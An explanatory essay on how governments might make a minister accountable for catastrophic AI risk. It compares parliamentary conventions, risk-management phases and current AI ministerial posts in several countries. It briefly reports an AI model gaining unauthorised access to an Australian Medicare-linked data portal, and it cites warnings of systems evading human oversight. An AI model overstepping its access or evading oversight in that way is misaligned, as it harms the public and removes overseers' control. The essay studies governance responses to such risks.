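# Making a Government Minister Responsible for Transformative AI Risk

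## What it means to make a minister responsible for a risk

In a parliamentary system, a minister is a politician who runs part of the government and answers to parliament for it. The public can find out which minister answers for most familiar dangers. In England, the health department leads on epidemics and the environment department on floods, and each is headed by a senior minister who must face questions when something goes wrong. Very advanced artificial intelligence could do harm on a national or global scale, but in most governments no minister clearly answers for preventing it. Whether one should, and which one, is a practical question about how governments divide their work, and the answer depends partly on what people mean by "responsible", since they use the word for several different things.

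### Transformative AI and its risk

Transformative AI is AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term includes systems that exceed human experts in most fields. The comparison goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2016 for a grant-maker then called the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version gave three ways to qualify. AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some other technology that drives the transition. They could do, at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Or a technology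 built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition directly.

The definition is based on effects, so a system can meet it without resembling a human mind or matching people at everything. That makes it broader than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can, and "superintelligence", which means one far better than people at nearly all of them. The focus on effects also makes the definition awkward for a government to use. Karnofsky conceded that even the detailed version was "far from precise", and nobody can confirm a change on the scale of the industrial revolution until much of it has happened.

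Transformative AI risk is the chance that such AI causes catastrophic harm. Someone could misuse a system to mount a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. People could lose control of a system that acts against their wishes. A small group could use AI to seize power over a country. Change could also come too fast for jobs, markets and public institutions to adapt.

Governments now discuss this because transformative AI looks much closer than it did. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of it arriving within twenty years. According to *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the leading laboratories and researchers are converging on a prediction that AI will match or exceed human ability in virtually all domains within a decade. Some company leaders expect this in under five years.

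Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in its *Technical primer* in November 2026 that companies already use AI agents to write code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. More capable AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce still more capable AI. The institute thought progress might slow down or speed up. If it speeds up, abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological misuse could arrive faster than anyone can measure them or develop safeguards. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. On the same day, according to the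 Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI.

### What a minister owes parliament

Individual ministerial responsibility is the convention that a minister must explain and defend their department's actions to parliament, and put right its mistakes. Britain has the best-documented version. Civil servants answer to ministers and ministers answer to Parliament, so elected members can question someone about every official act. The convention was unwritten for most of its history, but in 1997 both Houses passed resolutions stating it. *The accountability of civil servants*, a 2012 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, argues that these resolutions turned the convention into a clear parliamentary rule that only Parliament can change.

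Under the October 2025 edition of the UK Government's *Ministerial Code*, ministers must give Parliament accurate and truthful information and correct any inadvertent error at the earliest opportunity. They must account for the policies, decisions and actions of their departments and agencies, which means explaining them and defending them under questioning. When a department has made a mistake, its minister must also say what will change.

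Resignation is the last step, and it is rare. The code expects a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament to offer to resign, but the prime minister judges whether a breach has occurred and what should follow. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, says the outcome often depends on how severe the problem is and how well the minister can withstand calls from Parliament and the press to resign. Stephen Byers, a former transport secretary, admitted in 2005 that he had given a select committee inaccurate information, insisted that this was not deliberate, and apologised. People still cite Lord Carrington's 1982 resignation as foreign secretary, largely because so few ministers have followed his example. He accepted full responsibility for the Foreign Office's failure to foresee Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands.

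In 1954 Sir Thomas Dugdale, the minister of agriculture, resigned after an official inquiry into how his ministry had disposed of land at Crichel Down that the Air Ministry no longer needed after the war. He told the Commons that a minister must "accept full responsibility to Parliament for any mistakes and inefficiency of officials". Generations of students have learned the case as one of a blameless minister who resigned because his officials had made mistakes.

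Dugdale's resignation over Crichel Down is poor evidence that ministers resign for other people's mistakes. The Constitution Committee pointed out that the inquiry had named and criticised the civil servants, that Dugdale had been personally involved in the land transactions, and that his own backbenchers seemed to have lost confidence in him. David Allen Green writes in *Prospect* that papers released later suggest it suited Dugdale to claim he was selflessly taking the blame.

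The affair's legacy is a set of rules that the home secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, gave the Commons in the same debate. A minister must protect an official who carried out the minister's explicit order and defend one who acted properly within the minister's policy. If an official makes a mistake on a lesser matter, the minister accepts responsibility, promises to correct it and does not expose the official to public criticism. If an official behaves reprehensibly without the minister's knowledge or approval, the minister need not defend the conduct. Even then, the minister remains responsible to Parliament for the fact that something went wrong and must tell Parliament what happened.

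Later politicians tried to build on that difference. Lord Howard, home secretary from 1993 to 1997, told the Constitution Committee that ministers are accountable to Parliament for everything within their department's remit but are not responsible for all of it. On this view, accountability means answering for a decision and its consequences, while responsibility means deserving the praise or blame for having taken it. The dismissal of Derek Lewis as chief executive of the Prison Service, while Howard was home secretary, was one of the events that led to the 1997 resolutions.

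Peter Riddell, then director of the Institute for Government, warned the committee that one could "dance round" the distinction and get nothing practical from it. The committee rejected the distinction as a matter of constitutional principle, worried that ministers who could disclaim responsibility would do so whenever it suited them and still take credit for successes. That seems right as a rule for ministers already in office. But someone designing a new post does need the distinction, because a government can require a minister to give an account of AI risk without claiming that one person could have prevented every failure.

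A more basic objection is that departments have grown too large for the convention. Margaret Hodge, then chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, told the Lords inquiry that the Home Office had 28 civil servants when the convention took shape and 34,000 by 2012, and that no minister could be accountable for the actions of so many. The Constitution Committee still kept the convention, mainly because it saw no workable replacement. Civil servants cannot answer questions in the chamber, make statements there or take bills through it, so if a minister could reply that somebody else had decided the matter, Parliament would learn nothing.

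The committee concluded that the convention "leaves no gaps", which is true for the business of individual departments. But when a risk runs across several departments, each minister answers only for their own department's share, and the convention makes no minister responsible for the whole risk. Under the UK Government's code, the prime minister allocates functions between ministers. If a new function does not fall wholly within one minister's field, or ministers disagree about who should have it, the prime minister should give written approval, but somebody has to ask for that decision first.

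A minister's accountability also depends on rank. The code makes the minister in charge of a department solely accountable to Parliament for the powers on which the department's administration depends. That minister may delegate authority to a junior minister or an official, and junior ministers often handle a subject day to day. A junior minister with "AI" in the job title may therefore do most of the talking about AI while a more senior colleague is formally accountable.

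### Decisions that ministers take together

Ministers also share collective cabinet responsibility, which means they may argue freely in private but must present a united front once they have decided. Cabinet and its committees deal mainly with major policy questions, matters of critical public importance and disputes that departments have failed to settle between themselves. Their decisions bind every member of the government.

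Suppose one minister wants developers to pass a safety test before they release a powerful model, and another fears the test will drive investment abroad. Under the code, the department proposing the test must first discuss it with the other departments concerned, and the dispute should go to cabinet only if it can't be resolved another way. If the first minister loses, he or she must defend the result in Parliament and may not reveal who argued for what. By custom, the government will usually announce the result as the decision of the minister concerned, even if that minister opposed it.

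Collective decision-making lets an AI minister commit colleagues to a policy when they hold powers that the minister lacks. But it also keeps Parliament from knowing whether the minister argued for a precaution against catastrophe and was overruled, or never raised it.

### The official who answers for the money

One civil servant in each British department is personally accountable to Parliament. The accounting officer, normally the permanent secretary who heads the department's staff, answers for the propriety and regularity of its spending, for keeping proper accounts and for avoiding waste. Sarah Munby held the post at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led on AI until the prime minister redistributed its functions in July 2026 (UK Government, *Machinery of Government changes*). In the department's accountability system statement (DSIT, 2025), Munby accepted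 personal responsibility for safeguarding all the public funds in its charge. The secretary of state and other ministers still answered to Parliament for policies, decisions and actions.

The arrangement is effective because it creates a written record. If a minister plans spending that the accounting officer considers improper, the officer objects in writing and gives reasons. The minister can insist only by giving a written instruction. The officer must then obey, and sends the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office. This allows the Public Accounts Committee to see that the minister, not the officer, is responsible for the choice. A similar procedure applies when the officer doubts that a plan offers value for money.

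This arrangement concerns money, so a department could spend its whole AI safety budget properly and still have prepared for the wrong emergency. It is nevertheless a working example of a named official with a personal duty, a defined moment for objecting and a record that outsiders can inspect.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

When a government announces that somebody is responsible for a risk, it may mean any of these:

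- **Having the task.** It is this person's job to do the work or see that others do it.
- **Holding the powers.** This person has the legal authority, staff and money to make things happen, or to stop them.
- **Answering to parliament.** This person must explain what the government did and say what it will put right.
- **Taking the blame.** This person's reputation, and perhaps post, suffers if things go wrong.

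In a public case in 2007, the four fell to different people. Junior officials at HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, lost discs holding confidential information on 25 million people. Handling the data was their task. The legal powers over it belonged to the authority's commissioners, who run it at a distance from ministers. The chancellor of the exchequer, Alistair Darling, had to tell the Commons what had happened, although no one thought he had handled the discs himself. The authority's chairman, Paul Gray, resigned.

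Official language does little to distinguish these meanings. In DSIT's 2025 statement, ministers were accountable to Parliament for policy, the permanent secretary had "primary accountability" for public money, and directors general were "ultimately accountable for risk management". Each claim makes sense by itself, but together they leave unclear which of the three would answer for a disaster caused by an AI system.

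Officials often carry out a task while a minister answers for it, and this mismatch is mostly harmless. A more serious one arises when a minister must answer for a risk but cannot direct the departments able to reduce it, because the minister can then only try to persuade them. When someone holds powers but has no duty to answer for their use, parliament has nobody to question.

### Different owners at different stages

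Risk management also has stages, and one person doesn't have to be responsible for all of them. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (August 2023 version) divides the work into six phases. The definitions below follow that document, but the AI examples are illustrations.

| Phase | What the work involves | An AI example |
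|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Watching for new and changing risks | Tracking what new models can do |
| Assessment | Working out scenarios, including a reasonable worst case, with their likelihood and impact | Estimating how far a model would help someone make a biological weapon |
| Prevention | Stopping a risk from occurring or making it less severe | Requiring safeguards before release |
| Preparation | Writing plans for response and recovery, and testing them in exercises | Rehearsing the loss of control of an AI system |
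| Response | Dealing with the immediate effects of an emergency | Cutting off access to a dangerous system |
| Recovery | Rebuilding, and restoring people's wellbeing | Restoring services after an AI-run cyberattack |

Britain assigns these phases to a lead government department, which the Cabinet Office designates to plan for a given emergency and lead the response to it. The lead can change between phases because, for example, rescuing people from a flooded town takes different skills from rehousing them. In the 2023 list, the environment department led the response to floods in England and the housing department led the recovery. For volcanic ash that disrupts flights, the Met Office, the national weather service, identified the risk, and the transport department assessed it and handled everything afterwards.

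Governments will be tempted to give the early phases of AI risk to people who understand the technology and the later ones to people who understand emergencies, which may well be sensible. But prevention falls between the two groups and requires powers over companies that neither testers nor emergency planners usually have. It is also the phase that matters most for the worst outcomes, because recovery from a loss of human control may not be possible. People learn little from an announcement that a minister is "responsible for AI risk" unless the government specifies which phases it means.

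### Where there is no minister in parliament

Presidential systems divide the same duties differently. In the United States, the Constitution gives executive power to the president. The president nominates cabinet secretaries, who head departments as British secretaries of state do, and can dismiss them at will. The Senate must confirm them, and they may not sit in Congress. Day to day, they answer to the president.

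Congress oversees the secretary from outside. Its committees call secretaries to hearings and can subpoena documents, and Congress as a whole controls the department's budget. It cannot remove a secretary with a vote of no confidence. Its nearest equivalent is impeachment, which is slow and seldom succeeds. The House impeached the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, in February 2024, and the Senate dismissed the charges two months later. The United States also has no real counterpart to collective responsibility, because the cabinet advises the president, who can overrule all its members.

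A British prime minister can move a subject from one department to another at short notice, as Burnham did with AI in July 2026. American statutes often give a power to one named secretary, and the president generally needs Congress to move it. Assigning a risk by law in the United States is therefore harder than assigning it in Britain, and harder to undo. If a president assigns the risk by order alone, the next president can revoke the order.

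### Three basic choices

Governments in either system can assign responsibility for transformative AI risk in three basic ways. They can name an *accountable minister*, who answers for the risk as a whole, even where other departments hold some of the powers. They can appoint a *coordinator*, a senior official, usually near the head of government, who brings departments together but does not run them. Or they can use a *distributed model*, in which each department answers for the AI risks in its own field and no minister answers for the whole. Under this model, the health minister deals with AI in hospitals and the defence minister with AI in weapons.

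A government can have both an accountable minister and a coordinator, since the minister may well want someone to do the daily work of chasing other departments. A coordinator can also serve a distributed model, giving officials somebody to call, though parliament still has no single minister to question. The distributed model is the default if a government never takes up the question, because departments already answer for their own fields.

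## Defining the risk and finding out who holds it now

A government that wants to replace the distributed model first has to list what the new minister will be responsible for and who is responsible for each item now. Departments already hold many powers that bear on advanced AI, under laws written for germs, banks or power stations, and appointing an AI minister does not change those laws. Without the list, the minister may duplicate a colleague's work on one danger and wrongly assume that a colleague is dealing with another.

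### Five pathways and their usual homes

Transformative AI risk is too large and vague to assign as a whole. It is easier to assign as a set of pathways to catastrophe, because most of these resemble a danger that governments already know and can match to a department.

| Pathway | Who normally holds the powers | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological attack | Interior or security ministry (terrorism), health (outbreaks), trade (exports of dangerous materials) | Authority over the AI model that supplies the expertise |
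| AI-assisted cyberattack | National cyber agency, interior, defence, and the ministries for energy, transport and other vital services | Authority over the model, and enough staff if attacks multiply |
| Loss of human control | Nobody | A department with both the expertise and the power to stop a system |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Interior, defence, justice and the intelligence services | Protection if the plotters are in the government |
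| Sudden economic disruption | Finance, employment and welfare ministries, and the central bank | Early warning, and a say in how fast companies replace staff |

Existing departments are fairly well suited to handling biological and cyber attacks. Security ministries have spent decades dealing with terrorists who want weapons, and most rich countries have an agency that defends networks. AI makes these attacks easier, but the departments can keep doing much of what they already do. The finance ministry is the obvious owner of economic disruption, because only it can find very large sums at short notice, as many finance ministries did for wage subsidies in 2020.

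Responsibility for preventing a seizure of power is harder to assign. The ministries that would normally stop a coup command the soldiers, police and spies a plotter would want. Coups have often failed because people refused to obey orders, but a group with sufficiently capable AI might need fewer people to obey. If the group includes the head of government, no minister is in a good position to stop it, because the head of government can usually dismiss ministers. Part of the responsibility therefore belongs with courts, parliament and independent inspectors, even with a new minister in place.

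No part of government is an obvious choice to handle loss of human control over AI. A science or industry ministry may understand the technology, but it seldom manages emergencies. Cyber agencies and police can respond to a break-in, but they expect to find a person behind it.

Australia had a mild case in June 2026, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the federal authorities until September, as AAP's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reported. The prime minister's department then reviewed the response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures were "well designed and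 tested for malicious cyber activity" but not designed to identify and respond to a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so the government as a whole did not consider the wider implications early on.

The breach did little immediate damage, and one incident can't show how a government would handle a serious loss of control, but it does show how such an event is likely to come to a government's attention. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency whose site the model had entered, and the matter then looked like a cyber problem. It wasn't obvious who should deal with questions about what the model had been doing and whether its developer should have to answer for it.

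Risks can also be sorted by the stage of an AI system's life at which they arise. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) uses three stages: design, training and testing; immediate deployment and use; and longer-term diffusion through society. Janjeva and colleagues wanted British policymakers to tackle each risk as close to its source as possible. Their framework is less useful for finding an owner, since few governments have a department responsible for diffusion, but it exposes a weakness in a list of pathways. They argued that if general-purpose systems keep improving quickly, it may be impossible to predict every risk that will appear in each sector, so governments also need measures that apply while companies are still developing a model.

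All five pathways can begin with the same model in the same company. A department will recognise an outbreak or a bank failure as its responsibility, but most departments have no authority over a model that is still a commercial product under development. An inventory that lists only the pathways can therefore look complete and still omit model development, where prevention would be most useful.

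A better inventory adds a sixth row for the developers of the most capable models and a column for each phase of risk management, from anticipation to recovery. Each box should name a post and the law or budget that lets its holder act. A general statement that the government monitors the risk is not enough. Some boxes will be empty, and others will contain two posts, in which case someone will need to decide which one leads.

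### Emergencies and slow changes

The same exercise should mark which risks are acute and which are chronic. An acute risk is an event, such as an attack on the power grid, and a government needs an emergency plan for it that sets out who decides, who can disconnect what, and who tells the public. A chronic risk builds up over months or years and may never prompt a crisis meeting, but laws, budgets and inspections can change how it develops.

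Most of the pathways can be either acute or chronic. A biological attack is acute, while the spread of models that could help with one is chronic. People might lose control of an AI system in an afternoon, or they might hand it so many decisions over several years that they can no longer take them back. Mass redundancies within a few weeks would need emergency payments, while a slow decline in hiring would need changes to tax and training.

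Slow changes also make existing emergency plans out of date. PM&C concluded that AI will alter the likelihood, severity and consequences of many kinds of hazard, beyond cyber security, and that the agencies leading the response to each should reassess their plans. A health department's plan for a deliberate outbreak may assume that few people have the skill to cause one. If AI weakens that assumption, somebody has to tell the department, and this is policy work that must be done long before any emergency.

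The two kinds of work suit different people. Emergency planners are used to rehearsing and to making quick decisions with poor information, while policy officials spend years on consultation and legislation. A government that treats AI only as a chronic risk may have a strategy but no plan for the first night of a crisis. Treating AI only as an emergency may leave the companies' incentives unchanged, even if the government rehearses its response well.

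### How wide to draw the remit

The next decision is what the written remit covers. Many governments write only "AI", which is convenient but gives the minister far too many subjects.

In its response to a Senate inquiry on adopting AI, the Australian Government (2026) compared AI to electricity and the internet, as a general-purpose technology that can reshape productivity, business and public services. The comparison is reasonable and supports leaving ordinary uses of AI with the departments that know them. But governments also have energy ministers, who are responsible for the supply of electricity and not for everything people do with it. A minister for the most capable AI models could similarly be responsible for the models without being responsible for every use of them.

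A minister responsible for every AI issue has to weigh catastrophic risk against subjects that have deadlines and lobbies. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the Australian Government's National AI Plan, covers copyright, consumer law, medical software, fraud, "nudify" apps and national security. It mentions artificial general intelligence once, in a passage on international partnerships, as a future prospect on which security agencies work with other countries. Musicians and news publishers will ask for meetings about copyright, but nobody has yet been harmed by a loss of human control, so a minister can keep postponing work on that risk without hearing a complaint.

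A broad remit also gives one minister reasons both to speed up AI development and to slow it down. The minister who wants a company to build a data centre may have to tell the same company that its latest model is unsafe. This arrangement has an advantage, because a minister who can offer contracts and permits has influence that a minister responsible only for safety lacks. However, the public can't easily see how the minister has weighed the competing reasons.

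Limiting the remit to catastrophe creates the opposite problem. The powers that could prevent one, such as inspecting a developer or making it test a model before release, also apply to ordinary business, and the industry minister will want to keep them. A catastrophe is also hard to recognise at the start. Under a strict definition, a minister for catastrophic risk would have had no grounds to be told about the Medicare breach, which was probably the most useful warning Australia had that year.

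A minister's powers can be broader than the minister's duty. A government can make a minister accountable for a short list of severe outcomes, such as the five pathways, and still give that minister information about lesser incidents and authority over the most capable models, however customers use them.

### Existing ministers and what they answer for

By 2026 several countries had a minister with "AI" in the title, but the title is a poor guide to the job. Albania's "AI minister" is a piece of software called Diella, which the prime minister introduced to keep corruption out of public tenders, according to Ekantipur's *यी हुन् एआई मन्त्री बनाउने देश* (2026), a survey of AI ministers on a Nepali news site. It is more informative to ask whether the written remit mentions severe risk, whether the holder sits in cabinet, what legal powers come with the post, and whether the same person also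 promotes the industry.

| Country | Who holds AI | Severe risk in the remit? | In cabinet? | Legal powers | Also promotes AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Minister of AI and digital innovation | No | Yes | Few of the minister's own; a regulator is promised | Yes |
| France | Junior minister for AI and digital affairs | No | Below the economy minister | Few; EU bodies regulate the most capable models | Yes |
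| Australia | Several ministers, each in their own field | In the national plan, but with no single owner | Most of them | Existing laws; a regulator for frontier AI is planned | Some do |
| Japan | Minister of state for AI strategy | No; the law mentions crime, data leaks and copyright | Yes | Can investigate and advise, without fines | Yes |
| South Korea | Science minister | Partly; safety duties for the largest models | Yes, as a deputy prime minister | Can investigate, order corrections and impose small fines | Yes |
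| United Arab Emirates | Minister of state for AI | No | Yes | Mainly over the government's own use of AI | Yes |
| China | Several state and party bodies | In national safety documents, but with no single owner | Some heads do | Strong powers over public AI services | Some do |

In 2025 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, split the ministry for innovation, science and industry between Mélanie Joly, who took industry, and Evan Solomon, who took AI and digital innovation. BetaKit's *Mélanie Joly, Evan Solomon to run newly split Industry and Innovation portfolios* reported that Solomon would deliver a campaign promise of C$2.5 billion for broadband and data centres. That May, Carney sent all ministers a single mandate letter with seven priorities, none of which was preventing an AI catastrophe.

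Solomon also has no department. Under the Canada Gazette's *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister* (2025), officials from the industry department support him as AI minister, while Joly remains in charge of the department. This gives Solomon staff quickly and avoids an expensive reorganisation, but the officials' main statutory powers belong to another minister.

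Solomon's public message changed during 2026. A July interview was about why the government wants Canadians to adopt AI (Nichols, 2026, *Q&A*). In September he affirmed that Canada would have a technology regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). On 3 December he told reporters that countries needed to set up a global AI safety board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). So a minister whom Carney appointed largely to build an industry can come to care about severe risk. But the post's founding documents did not require this, and a successor could drop the subject without breaking any duty.

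The law firm Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) lists France and Canada as the G7 countries that had senior AI posts before Britain gave its AI minister a place at cabinet. France's post is more junior than Canada's. In the government formed in October 2025, the minister for AI and digital affairs was attached to the economy minister. France's institute for evaluating AI safety works under both the economy ministry and the prime minister's national security secretariat. The European Commission supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. French parliamentarians can question the AI minister about loss of control, but the minister has little direct authority over it.

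The United Arab Emirates has had an AI minister since 2017, longer than any other country. According to Ekantipur, the minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, is tasked with carrying out a strategy to make the country a world leader in AI, putting a chief AI officer in every ministry, training 100,000 programmers and encouraging start-ups. These are the duties of a minister for AI adoption. Although the chief AI officers aren't there to handle crises, they could be useful in one, since someone in each ministry would at least know which systems it relies on.

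Japan has placed AI closer to the centre of government. Its AI law of 2025 created a strategy headquarters that brings all ministers together under the prime minister. But the law mainly promotes research and use, and its provisions on harm let the government investigate and give guidance but set no fines. In the cabinet of October 2025, the minister for AI strategy was also responsible for economic security, science and technology policy, space policy and several other subjects. Economic security fits well with severe AI risk, but the whole portfolio was a lot for one minister.

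South Korea's science minister is the nearest thing in the table to an accountable minister with statutory duties and powers over developers of powerful models. The country's AI framework act, in force since January 2026, requires developers whose systems exceed a threshold of training computation to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to report the results to the minister. The minister can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), which is trivial for a large AI company, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The act also requires the same minister to develop the industry, and its safety duties do not mention any of the five pathways.

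China's government has strong powers but no AI minister. The Cyberspace Administration, which is also an office of the Communist Party, leads on the rules for public chatbots and can require a security assessment. Industry, science, police and planning bodies share the other responsibilities. Official documents are more explicit about severe risk than most ministerial remits elsewhere. China's AI safety governance framework covers loss of control and help with biological weapons, and the 2025 national emergency plan includes AI security. But the framework is guidance, and foreigners can't easily tell which official would answer for a failure, or to whom. China has no equivalent of ministerial responsibility to an elected parliament.

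Governments created most of these posts when they saw AI mainly as an economic opportunity, which probably explains why the "promotes AI" column is so full. It also means that a government can't assume it has assigned responsibility for severe risk just because it has an AI minister.

### Australia's working distributed model

Australia has described its arrangement more openly than most countries. Its government wrote in its national plan that agencies and regulators "will retain responsibility" for AI harms in their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator oversees AI in medical devices, and the attorney-general leads on privacy law. An AI Safety Institute monitors and tests models and passes what it learns to ministers and regulators, who decide whether to act.

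This model has advantages. A regulator that has spent years on medical software already understands it and doesn't need guidance from a new minister, and most AI harms will continue to look like medical, financial or criminal problems. The model also avoids the delay and confusion of moving staff between departments.

This arrangement covers the five pathways less well. The Department of Home Affairs leads on national security policy for AI and coordinates a group of agencies on synthetic biology, so there is at least a convenor for biological attack. The government has a well-established system for handling cyberattacks, with a National Cyber Security Coordinator. The employment minister leads on AI in the workplace, but that falls short of responsibility for a sudden collapse in employment. The institute studies loss of control but can only advise. The plan names nobody to deal with the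 risk of a seizure of power. It also left open how the government's crisis framework, which names lead ministers for other hazards, would handle harms from AI.

In July 2026 the Australian Government tried to show that the parts of its AI policy fitted together. Six ministers and assistant ministers issued its *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) dates to 20 July. Each of the five priorities had a named lead. The communications minister would legislate a digital duty of care, requiring AI companies to design for safety and address potential harm. The attorney-general would consult on privacy reform and develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. The employment minister would lead on safety at work, and an assistant minister would lead on consumer problems such as prices that companies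 set by tracking their customers.

Naming the leads was worthwhile, because a member of parliament can now ask a particular person why privacy reform is late. But none of the five priorities concerns biological attack, cyberattack or loss of control. The ministers said the list was not exhaustive and pointed to the institute, which had begun testing frontier systems and had arranged alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Even so, ministers had been named to lead on the consumer risks but not on the severe ones.

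Two days later, Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, sharply criticised the priorities in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* (Fraser, 2026). Fraser's main complaint was that they were mostly old policies the government had neglected. The government had committed to the duty of care in late 2024, and in 2023 a royal commission had recommended regulating automated decisions. Fraser could not see how the priorities fitted together, or who would make them fit. Fraser also thought the safety institute's A$29.9 million over four years was too little for everything the government expected of it.

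Fraser also recounted what happened to a stronger proposal. Ed Husic, then industry and science minister, worked towards mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI through two and a half years of consultation. Tim Ayres replaced Husic in a reshuffle in May 2025, and the government later abandoned the guardrails with almost no explanation. The episode is better evidence for putting a written duty behind a safety policy, so that a new minister who drops the policy has to explain why, than it is against the distributed model, because a reshuffle can remove a single accountable minister just as easily.

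Some of the criticism is a little harsh. An old promise is worth more with a named minister than without one, and Fraser accepted that the duty of care could be general and flexible enough to be the basis of a coherent policy. The complaint about who would make the parts fit together is harder to answer. Five days before the joint release, the government had created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, but its job was to speed up new national standards, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. Much of the announcement dealt with the electricity, water and location of large data centres. In the same release, Ayres spoke of "securing critical AI investments".

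Australia has nevertheless been moving towards central control of AI. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Television interview* with the ABC, Sarah Ferguson asked Anthony Albanese what was driving the switch to "more central control" of AI, and he replied that the government was determined to shape the change. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the Medicare review and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. According to Xinhua, the companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, and report incidents quickly. The regulator will be able to impose significant penalties.

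If parliament passes the law, Australia will have authority over developers, which was the emptiest part of the inventory. It will still need to decide who answers for how the regulator uses that authority. Neither AAP nor Xinhua named a responsible minister when reporting the announcement, and at least three are plausible: the industry minister, who also seeks investment from AI companies; the home affairs minister, who has the security role; and the prime minister, whose department houses the Office of AI. Both houses had already set up a joint select committee on AI in August, as Baker McKenzie noted, so parliament has one committee that can ask about the whole subject, though it may need to call several ministers to get an answer.

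## One accountable minister or shared responsibility

Australia could make one minister responsible for severe AI risk as a whole, or it could divide the responsibility among ministers and try to ensure that together they cover all of it. Britain's government was still defending shared responsibility in January 2026. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records a House of Lords exchange in which the government said that existing expert regulators would handle AI, informed by the AI Security Institute's findings. The peer who had asked the question replied that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", a risk that no existing regulator had as its field.

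### The problem of many hands

The best-known argument for naming one accountable minister is that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

Suppose a terrorist uses an AI model to make a pathogen. A testing body had reported that the model was somewhat better at biology than its predecessor. The industry ministry had decided not to make safeguards compulsory, the interior ministry had ranked other threats higher, and the health ministry had postponed an exercise. All of them contributed, and each can say that its decision looked reasonable at the time. An official may add that somebody else in the job would have done the same. Thompson (2017),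 in *Designing Responsibility*, pointed out that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and nobody is responsible. He rejected this and several other excuses, but conceded that even after investigators have blamed each individual as far as is fair, the total blame can fall well short of the harm.

People usually blame whoever is at the top, or the whole organisation. Thompson thinks both responses distort responsibility, because the person at the top may have been unable to prevent the outcome, and blaming everyone treats careful and careless officials alike. His work therefore does not support appointing a minister merely to have somebody to sack. He proposes choosing particular people in advance to monitor how an organisation is structured and, when the structure is dangerous, to fix it or recommend a fix. If they neglect this duty, "we will know whom to blame", whoever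 else contributed to the disaster. Thompson notes the irony that his remedy involves even more people, although their duties are more precise.

For AI, the precise duty could be to find the gaps between departments and get them closed. Outsiders can check whether a minister has done that, for example by asking whether the minister knew that no department could inspect a developer, and what he or she did about it. It is much harder to show that a minister who is merely "responsible for AI safety" has failed.

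Governments also need to assign the duty before anything goes wrong. The commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks chose not to blame individuals, and one of its co-chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". After an AI catastrophe, investigators will probably have similar political reasons to be vague about who was at fault.

Thompson wants the people with this duty to be independent and knowledgeable, but he admits that these aims conflict, because much of the useful knowledge comes from friends inside the organisation. A minister for AI risk would have the same difficulty. AI companies know the most about their own models, so a minister who stays close to them will learn more but also depend on them more.

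### Money, cabinet time and warnings

A single minister also has a reason to fight for the subject's budget and for cabinet time. If six departments share a risk, it is a small item in each budget. When the finance ministry asks for savings, each department can cut its item without much visible harm, and none will see that the other five have done the same. A minister whose reputation depends on the total will notice the combined cut. Ministers also raise in cabinet the matters they expect to answer for.

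The minister's rank matters because a minister outside cabinet has to persuade a colleague to make the argument there. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, linked his seat at the cabinet table to the government's duty to keep the country safe (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

A single accountable minister should also be faster, because nobody has to settle whose decision it is. When Britain set up an AI taskforce in 2026, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* cited the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 as proof that an empowered unit with clear accountability to the prime minister can get extraordinary results. That is fair, but accountability alone would not have bought any vaccines. The Vaccine Taskforce also had a great deal of money and a product to spend it on. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one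 mission* drew a more demanding lesson from the same case, arguing that the new taskforce needs powers to direct departments that block progress, a ring-fenced budget, fast ministerial approval and permission to spend on bets that may fail. The paper aimed to speed up British AI, but its point about powers applies equally to risk.

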